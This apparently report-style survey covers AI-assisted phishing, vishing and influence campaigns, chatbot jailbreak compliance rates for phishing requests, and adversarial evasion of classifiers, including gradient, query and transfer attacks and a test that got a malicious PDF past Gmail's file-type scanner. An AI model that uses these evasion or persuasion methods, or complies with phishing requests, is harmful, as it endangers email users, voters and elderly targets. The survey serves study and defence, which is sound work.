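*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person got one to three emails over a few days, 268 in all. Twelve people (11%) clicked, or about 4.5 for every 100 emails sent.

The trial showed that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether such phishing works better than the ordinary kind. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Of 91 emails written by Meta's models, eight succeeded, while none of the 73 from DeepSeek and GPT did. Ranking the models on that basis would be unreliable because the emails also used different templates.

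Heiding and Lermen also tested whether six leading chatbots of the time would write such emails. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the four prompt styles tested. Companies have since replaced most of these models, but a request for a phishing email can still look exactly like an honest one.

### Conversations and phone calls

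In romance-baiting, a fraudster wins a victim's trust through an online relationship and then uses it to get money. Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia run this fraud from compounds where trafficked workers each handle dozens of chats at a time. The main expense is labour after the victim's first reply, so a model that can carry on the conversation cuts costs more than one that writes a better opening message.

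*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in a controlled experiment where participants chatted with a partner for seven days. Participants trusted the AI partner significantly more. When the partner asked them to do something, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. Chatting with someone for a week in a study is much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings, but AI costs so much less than human operators that it would be worth using even if it were slightly less persuasive.

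*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, 2024) describes ViKing, a bot built from publicly available AI services that carries out phishing by phone call, or "vishing". In an experiment with 240 participants, ViKing persuaded many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. Participants generally found the conversations realistic, and voice systems have had two more years to improve since then.

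Criminals already combine email with calls. Microsoft describes attackers who sign a victim up for thousands of newsletters, wait for the inbox to fill, and then phone or message, posing as IT support and offering to fix the problem. Victims who accept install software that gives the attacker control of their computer. Microsoft does not claim that AI makes these calls, but a bot like ViKing would save the caller's time, which is the largest part of the work.

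### APT42, UNC2970 and the scam compounds

AI providers' reports show how some attackers use AI for phishing outside of trials. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 tracker reports that APT42, which works for the Iranian government, used Gemini to find official email addresses and gather information on organisations that its targets might do business with. The group also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that the target would be likely to respond to. It used Gemini for help with translation and unfamiliar phrases too.

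UNC2970 is a North Korean group that poses as recruiters to approach people in the defence industry. It used Gemini to profile valuable targets and to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. A recruiter who gets the job title or pay wrong arouses suspicion, and attackers used to need time to collect these details.

Both groups used AI mainly for research, the slowest part of the manual process that Heiding and colleagues timed. There are no success rates for these cases because Google generally could not see the targets' inboxes.

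The evidence from ordinary fraud is more direct in that some of it comes from people who did the work. Reuters journalists, who collaborated with Heiding and Lermen, documented people whom gangs had abducted and forced to work in Southeast Asian scam compounds, where they had to use language models on their targets.

### Defences

The old advice for spotting phishing was to look for spelling mistakes and odd grammar. Language models make few such errors in any major language, so clean writing no longer suggests that a message is safe. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers generated emails from people's public social media posts and showed 70 participants a mix of phishing and harmless messages. Participants found the AI-written phishing less suspicious than real phishing emails and, on average, even less suspicious than the harmless messages.

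Training employees helps less than its popularity suggests. heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* describes a trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare provider over eight months. The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by only 1.7 percentage points, and few people paid attention to the training or finished it. Other studies have found larger benefits. In Braunschweig, where training is routine, staff had become fairly good at ignoring generic phishing, but the tailored emails still fooled one in ten.

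Spam filters have long relied on recognising text or links that somebody has already reported. This works badly when every recipient gets a different email. The Braunschweig trial bypassed the university's commercial filter so that all the emails would arrive, but when the researchers ran their emails through it, the filter flagged 1 of 3,949.

A language model can do better as a filter. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 381 emails, and it caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in seven, which would be unacceptable in an office, would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 18. Attackers can also test their drafts on the same models and revise them until they pass. Filters are more likely to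 catch a campaign by the details it reuses, such as sender names and web domains.

Heiding and Lermen have more confidence in cryptographic proof of who sent a message, because it doesn't depend on what the message looks like. It would stop a stranger from posing as a known bank, but not an attacker who has broken into a colleague's mailbox and replies to an existing conversation from there. This method is common in business email compromise, where criminals use a hijacked or imitated work account to redirect payments.

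Some people will always click, so it makes sense to limit the damage a click can do. With an ordinary second login step, the user types a code from a text message or an app, and a fake login page can pass that code to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, prevent this. The user's device holds a secret key that works only with the web address where the user registered it, so a lookalike site gets nothing it can use, however convincing the email was. Microsoft recommends these methods for all accounts.

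They do not stop device code phishing, in which the attacker starts a login and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on the genuine login page. When the victim signs in, the attacker receives the access. Microsoft saw a sharp rise in device code phishing in the first half of 2025. Login by code is meant for devices that are awkward to type on, such as televisions, and an organisation that doesn't need it can switch it off.

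Payment checks protect people even after they have been deceived. A company can require staff to confirm any change of bank details by calling a number it already has on file, and to get a second person's approval for large transfers. These rules work equally well against human and AI fraudsters because they don't depend on how persuasive the message was. Banks can protect their customers in a similar way. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

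## Fake news and influence campaigns made with AI

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what a whole population believes or does, usually without people knowing who is behind it. Unlike a phishing email, which succeeds if it fools one recipient, it has to sway many people. Some of its material is disinformation, meaning false claims spread to deceive, but slanted true stories can serve the same purpose.

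An influence campaign has to produce content, publish it through accounts or websites that look genuine, get it in front of people and convince them. The Russian Internet Research Agency, which targeted the 2016 US election, is the best-known example from before generative AI. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, its team of 400 published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. A language model can now write one team member's weekly output, about two and a half pieces, in a minute or so. But *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content there, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

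### What gets cheaper

AI makes content, including translations, images and voices, much cheaper to produce, which lets smaller operators run influence campaigns. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such campaigns as a service.

AI also makes it easier to create believable fake accounts. Influence campaigns have long had many accounts post the same message, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls "CopyPasta". They do this because repetition makes a claim seem truer, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. A model can reword the message for every account, so that readers see what look like independent opinions and platforms can't find the network by searching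 for identical text.

AI helps much less with distribution. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, says in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that a campaign can keep editing a post until some versions get past the moderators. Even then, a new account has no followers and advertising space costs money.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared propaganda written by people with propaganda written by GPT-3, a now obsolete model (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help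 pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from better-edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

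The last row overstates GPT-3's performance because the researchers chose the best articles by looking at how participants had responded. The highest of three noisy results tends to be high even when the three articles are equally good. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay for a test. The other rows are more reliable, and they show an old model coming within a few points of professional propagandists with little human help.

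Later experiments tested conversations with AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that the model did not try to persuade. A 200-word message from a model shifted the average rating by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model shifted it by about 10. A month later, roughly 40% of the conversation's effect remained.

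Tailoring a message to its target, which made a clear difference in the phishing trials, hardly mattered here. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. That instruction also made some models less accurate. Claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. But lying did not seem to cause the gain in persuasion, because one model told to make things up was no more persuasive than before.

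Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model write at least 12 possible replies, trained a second model to predict which would shift a person's opinion most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. This finding is the most useful to a propagandist because a small open model can run privately, where no provider can close the account.

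Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 people. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition was 13.5 percentage points higher than in the control group among people who had watched a campaign video, and 20.3 points higher among those who had chatted with a model. These are shares of people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured points on a rating scale. The comparison between video and chatbot isn't quite fair, since the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over a seven-turn conversation. The models were also more persuasive on the minimum wage, but the campaign video had failed to play, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier study instead. The models never refused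 to argue the side they were given.

All three experiments put the material in front of people who had agreed to take a survey. They tested belief and skipped distribution.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

The best field evidence concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and used invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Most of its articles came from other outlets and provided cover for more than a dozen fabricated stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

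Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, every article was a near word-for-word copy of a story on another site. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. The operators also left some of the model's remarks in the published text. One article from 20 September ended with a note that GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. Other remarks mentioned a cynical tone towards NATO or gave the model's score for a story, which presumably helped the operators choose what to rewrite.

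After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the spring and early summer. Wack and colleagues chose that busier period for comparison because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have made the increase look larger. They can't rule out that something else, such as the budget, changed in the same week.

They also report that the site covered a greater range of topics. For each article they estimated the proportion p that belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy,

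H = −Σ p log p

which is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. But an average taken article by article shows how many topics each article mixes. A site that ran only pure crime stories and pure sports stories would score zero, however many of each it published. The sources are better evidence of a wider range. Before the switch the site copied mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and from the Russian broadcaster RT. Afterwards it could take stories from mainstream outlets and have the model add the slant, or translate Russian state media into English. Coverage of guns and crime rose sharply, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

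Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the site switched to GPT-3. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older set did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. GPT-3's rewrites were therefore about as persuasive as text copied from partisan outlets, and the site published more than twice as much of them. The study did not measure whether more people read the site. GPT-3's articles served as background for the yacht story, which spread because real people shared it with their own audiences.

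### Operation Overload and the cloned journalists

The operators of another pro-Russian campaign, known as Operation Overload or Matryoshka, try to get journalists to spread their material. They post fake videos, screenshots and photographs of graffiti on Telegram and X, then email newsrooms and fact-checkers asking them to investigate it. *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, which investigated the campaign with the non-profit Reset Tech, concluded that the aim was to waste journalists' time and get the stories repeated in published debunkings. According to the security company Recorded Future (2024), the campaign had targeted more than 800 media and research organisations since August 2023.

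AI increased the campaign's output. CheckFirst's third report counted more than 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. By the time of that report, the campaign had spread to Bluesky and TikTok. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the operators made most of the fakes with the help of AI, largely consumer tools that are free online. They could turn one story into several items at almost no cost.

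Some of the videos imitate the voices of real people. One that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May 2026 opens with part of a genuine news report, showing a real journalist speaking. It then cuts to a montage of other pictures while a voice delivers an invented message. The voice matches the journalist's so closely that Google suspects AI voice cloning. This method doesn't require faking the journalist's face, and the genuine opening makes the rest of the video more believable.

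The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, documented the same method in *Stolen voices*. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*, ISD found that the campaign impersonated academics more often than it impersonated other people, probably because professors carry authority but few viewers know what they sound like. The campaign produced a lot of content but had limited reach. ISD analysed at least 135 posts from early 2025, and the AI Incident Database identifies one that reportedly went viral, a video claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine.

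Influence campaigns harm the people whose voices they steal, even if nobody believes the videos. In *Dealing with Deepfakes*, Reporters Without Borders counted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025, and it regards these as only the visible part of the problem.

### Could AI personas fake a consensus?

Schroeder and colleagues expect malicious AI swarms, which they consider worse than a flood of articles. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Such agents could join many communities and stay for months. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence, so a reader who sees dozens of apparently unrelated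 people agree may conclude that the view is common. Swarms could also undermine the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on people judging independently, because one operator would be behind all the agents' judgments.

The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a campaign that OpenAI called "Sneer Review". Chinese operatives had ChatGPT write comments criticising a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then had it write an article falsely claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash.

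*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran AI-driven campaigns on a simulated social network with up to 100,000 agents and recorded how far the agents' beliefs moved. The researchers set a rule in advance for how much each encounter could change a belief, and they say that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is useful for studying how a campaign might unfold and what traces it would leave.

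### The case for distribution as the bottleneck

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that even if AI were used only to produce misinformation, most of it would fail to reach people and hold their attention. Voters already see more political messages than they can take in, and most get their news from a few sources they trust. Simon and Altay also think demand is limited, because the people who consume a lot of misinformation seek it out and already have plenty. They add that people can mislead others well enough without AI, for example by putting a false caption on a real photograph.

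They also doubt that mass persuasion works well in any form. They cite a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Kalla is also a co-author of the 2026 chatbot experiments, in which a campaign video shifted opinion on a policy by 13.5 points. Policy opinions are easier to change than votes, and people taking a survey pay attention to the video. So even if chatbots persuade people 50% more than adverts do in a survey, they might not change many votes.

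*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48–$74 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. This saving of roughly a quarter to a half is much smaller than in phishing, where AI can cut the cost of a tailored message by a factor of hundreds. Traditional campaigning is also much easier to scale up. The 2025 estimate comes from simulations, and newer models might do better.

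Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 findings support Simon and Altay. The group saw operatives from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use Gemini for research, translation and writing, but this had not given influence campaigns "breakthrough capabilities", and Google had not found the resulting content in circulation. These findings cover only Gemini's users, however, and the same analysts found Operation Overload's cloned voices by monitoring the open internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only around 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, because AI-written text is hard to recognise.

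Limited attention is less of an obstacle when a campaign needs to reach only one person. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites an African leader who contacted President Macron after seeing an AI-made video about a fictitious coup in France. Attention is also easier to get in a crisis, when people want news and reliable reports are scarce. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more impact where few other messages circulate. During the 2025–2026 conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-made images and video that exaggerated Iran's military strength, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026).

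The most serious objection is that people increasingly take their questions to AI. In a survey cited by Xinhua, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information through an AI search summary. Anyone who can influence the answers, including propagandists who plant articles for chatbots to repeat, can reach these people without paying for their attention.

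### The 2026 US midterms

The American elections of November 2026 were the largest test so far, though not a controlled one. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads and more than $187 million spent promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. That averages over $600,000 per ad, although advertisers choose AI partly because it makes ads cheap to produce.

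KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money behind such ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, also a Democrat, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but both men won. These results don't show whether the ads worked, because Democrats won nearly everywhere and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads. Many of the ads were also too absurd to deceive anybody, so they are weak evidence of what a convincing fake would do.

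Covert campaigns had trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that the analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they drew came from their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, published more than 150,000 posts through more than 50 fake accounts and used over 1,000 bots to boost them. Its targets included Israeli and French elections.

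UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Cyabra studied about 274,000 posts on six races and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. In the race for governor of Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates' posts, which is consistent with an attempt to fake public opinion. But real users accounted for 99.8% of the views on X. People ran some of the fake profiles, and Cyabra could not establish where the networks came from or whether they changed any votes.

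This evidence favours Simon and Altay for now. But it comes from networks that investigators found, and a swarm like the one Schroeder and colleagues describe would be the hardest kind to find. Election results also don't measure slower damage. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust, partly because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss genuine evidence as made up.

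### Labels, provenance marks and takedowns

About 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, according to KPBS, and not all of them require a disclaimer. Labeling rules only affect campaigns that obey the law, and covert foreign operators ignore them. The midterms offer little evidence about the effect of labels, since many viewers could tell without one that the ads were AI-made. In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues listed how labels affect belief as an open question. Labels also don't show voters whether a claim is true, because an AI-made video can illustrate something true and an ordinary photograph can carry a false caption.

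A provenance mark is a record attached to a file, often with a cryptographic signature, that shows which device or organisation produced it and whether anyone has edited it since. If a broadcaster signed its reports, the spliced video from Operation Overload would fail the check. But the operators could post it without a signature, and only viewers who had learned to expect one would be suspicious. Recording a video from the screen also loses the record. Marks look more promising as a way for honest publishers to prove that real footage is real, which would help with the problem Ahmed describes. There is little field evidence that they change what people believe.

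Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) reports that researchers tested AI companies' safeguards before the midterms with prompts designed to create election misinformation, and that several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

Takedowns have the longest record of any countermeasure, with mixed results. After DC Weekly was exposed, its operators quickly set up several similar sites and kept publishing. Operation Overload was still producing videos in 2026, two years after CheckFirst described it. X had removed some of its posts before ISD's analysts could record them, which may help explain the campaign's limited reach, but so may a lack of interest among viewers. Companies report how many accounts they close, which doesn't show how many people would otherwise have seen the material.

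YouTube now lets anyone look for deepfakes of themselves and ask for their removal, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. This helps politicians and actors with staff to watch for fakes more than it helps the little-known academics whom Operation Overload tends to impersonate.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. Accounts that push the same story at suspiciously related times leave a statistical trace even when every post is worded differently. The researchers expect attackers to respond by imitating the patterns of real grassroots movements, so the aim is to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover. They also doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising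 money.

Finding such networks often takes information that no single company has. Axios reports that in the US, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department have all cut the offices that exchanged this information with private companies. Ahead of the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units, although Meta and other social media companies had also shrunk the teams that police their platforms.

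## Altered inputs that make a classifier err

An evasion attacker wants a classifier to fail on a particular input, whereas the fraudsters and propagandists described so far want a model that works well. To cause the failure, the attacker has to alter the input so that it crosses the decision boundary between one category and another.

### A search for a small change

Let x be the input, written as a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and let f(x) be the category the model assigns to it. The attacker searches for a change δ such that

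f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ at most ε

where ε is a limit that keeps the altered input close to the original. "Size" can mean the largest change to any one feature, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, or the number of features that differ. For pictures, researchers often limit the change to each feature, because people don't notice if every pixel gets very slightly lighter or darker.

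The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and flags the input if the score is above zero. The toy spam filter with its four words is linear, with b = −2.

Changing feature i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. If no feature may move by more than ε, the most that feature i can take off the score is ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets this by lowering the feature if its weight is positive and raising it if its weight is negative. The best change overall is therefore

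δ = −ε · sign(w)

which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose there are 1,000 features, the weights have an average size of 0.1 and ε is 0.02. The score falls by 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2. An input that scored +1.5, which the classifier would have flagged, now scores −0.5 and gets through.

Each feature moves the score by only about 0.002, but all 1,000 move it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided whether each feature went up or down by 0.02, the score would typically change by about 0.002 × √1,000 ≈ 0.06, and the input would stay flagged. The chosen changes move the score about 32 times as far as random ones, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of features. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 features, the ratio is nearly 400 if the weights are all of similar size.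 A developer can therefore test a classifier on thousands of noisy inputs without finding a problem, and an attacker can still fool it with changes no bigger than the noise.

### From weighted sums to neural networks

The score of a neural network isn't a simple weighted sum, but over a small enough distance it behaves almost like one:

score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the score with respect to each feature. It replaces the w of the linear case. Developers compute gradients during training to work out how to adjust the parameters. An attacker can use the same software to adjust the input while keeping the parameters fixed.

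The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, δ = −ε · sign(g), which can fail to cause an error because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls any feature that has moved by more than ε back to that limit. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on linear spam filters to 2004 and the use of gradients against neural networks to 2013.

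In a well-known example that Patel reproduces, a photograph still looks like a panda to people after the change, but the model classifies it as a gibbon. The method also works on sound. In 2018, researchers in Bochum hid voice commands in recordings of birdsong, and a speech recognition system picked them up but people did not. One explanation for this weakness is that models learn patterns that help predict the category but mean nothing to people.

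### Attacks without the parameters

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which most attackers don't have. Some can estimate the gradient by sending queries. If the service returns a score, the attacker can nudge one feature at a time and record how the score changes. In the linear example above, 1,001 queries would reveal every weight. If the service returns only a verdict, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired verdict and move it towards the input they want misclassified, keeping only the steps that leave the verdict unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

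An attack that needs only a few hundred queries may still fail against a service that monitors for them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, whose outer layers are meant to stop bulk activity, including repeated querying. The verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which version of a message failed or why.

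In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered input against a substitute model and then tries it on the real target, which avoids most of the queries. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent test on a working product. The researchers, most of them from Google, attacked Gmail's malware scanning with the company's permission. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so a small neural network called Magika identifies each file's type and helps route it to the right scanner. The researchers attacked Magika, not the scanners. A scanner for Windows programs is unlikely to recognise what is wrong with a malicious PDF.

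An altered malicious file still has to open and do its damage, so the researchers changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. The researchers then sent a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. Besides fooling Magika, they had to choose a file that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise and avoid Gmail's checks on file names.

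Nasr and colleagues had an advantage because Google had published Magika and was running the same version in Gmail. To test what would happen if Google kept its version secret, they trained a substitute on similar data from a different random starting point. Attacks developed on the substitute succeeded against the target only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with 90% for a direct attack. But when they trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, the success rate rose towards that of a direct attack. Keeping the parameters secret makes attacks harder for someone who can train models, but doesn't prevent them.

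### Glasses and road signs

An attacker who edits a digital picture controls every pixel, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sticker, which a car's camera sees from changing distances and angles and in different light. A pattern of tiny changes can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but it may stop working when the camera moves a metre.

To make an altered object fool a classifier from many views, researchers simulate those views and compute the change that works best on average. One team printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Another used black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. Systems that find objects in a scene are harder to fool than those that label a single picture, because they examine many overlapping regions at different scales and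 the attack has to work in all of them.

The changes that survive these conditions are usually large and visible, so the small ε in the mathematics does not describe them well. They work because people take them for fashion or vandalism.

### What attackers do in practice

In 2019, Patel called crafted changes of this kind purely academic, while spammers were constantly finding new ways past filters. Three years later, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found none that came from a gradient attack. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise web pages that imitate known brands.

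In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples (Vassilev and colleagues, describing the same study, give a total of 4,600). Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found pages whose makers had used decades-old techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Simple methods also worked in a 2021 anti-phishing contest, in which teams had to get past a detector they could only query. The winning team, with 320 queries, and the third-placed team, with 608, both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

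*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that a phishing detector of this kind blocks pages it confidently rates as phishing, lets through those it confidently rates as harmless, and sends only the rest to human analysts. A page altered so skilfully that the detector was sure it was harmless would never reach the analysts, so the phishing evidence would not include it. Apruzzese and colleagues took this into account and concluded that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

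Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and ran them through published research detectors. Phishpedia, which compares a page's logo with a stored list, caught 88% of pages imitating brands on its list after the researchers updated the logos. It also flagged 16% of legitimate pages, far too many for everyday use. PhishIntention, a more cautious design, flagged no legitimate pages but missed a third of the phishing pages.

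The researchers then made their own alterations to the logos of 110 well-known brands and placed the pages at lookalike web addresses. They compared obvious changes with subtle ones computed using five published attack methods.

| Change to the logo | Caught by Phishpedia | Caught by PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Subtle computed changes | 58.8% | 21.0% |
| Switched between capitals and small letters | 35.6% | 11.1% |
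| Different colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Removing the logo, which takes a few seconds, hurt detection far more than any of the general methods for making subtle changes. An attacker could presumably do better than these methods by tuning the changes to one detector, but would have little reason to.

Ji and colleagues also examined 1,000 real pages that Phishpedia had missed. In 74% of them, the logo or its surroundings visibly differed from the stored version. The most common difference was an outdated logo, which could be a deliberate trick but could equally be a phisher reusing an old template. In the remaining 26%, the logo looked right. Ji and colleagues think some of these pages may contain deliberate, barely visible changes, but a badly compressed image could produce the same result.

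Crude tricks do have a drawback, because a phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a machine. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, including people with IT expertise, and others fooled hardly anyone. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. A subtle change would keep a page convincing, which may be a phisher's best reason to learn how to make one. Other tricks also keep the page intact. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues study pages that delay displaying their content to defeat detectors that judge a page by its appearance.

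People have attacked identity checks in similar ways. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verified identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The people responsible, many of them seeking unemployment benefits, wore masks, held up pictures or videos of other people, or used deepfakes. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face recognition as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of these methods required knowing how the model worked. Convincing deepfakes have become much easier to make since 2020.

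Researchers have evaded commercial security products several times. They found a universal method for evading Cylance's AI malware detector, and they got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute model and studying it. Vassilev and colleagues list both as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks by criminals. The clearest real case is from 2026, when the espionage group mentioned earlier had AI agents rewrite its malware until no security product detected it. This kind of search uses only the detectors' verdicts and needs no gradient.

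Gradient attacks are least practical against network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in the traffic on a company's network. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker doesn't have the model's parameters and can't query the detector. An attacker also can't independently change features such as the number of packets, total bytes and average packet size, so many of the changes a gradient attack computes describe traffic that could not exist.

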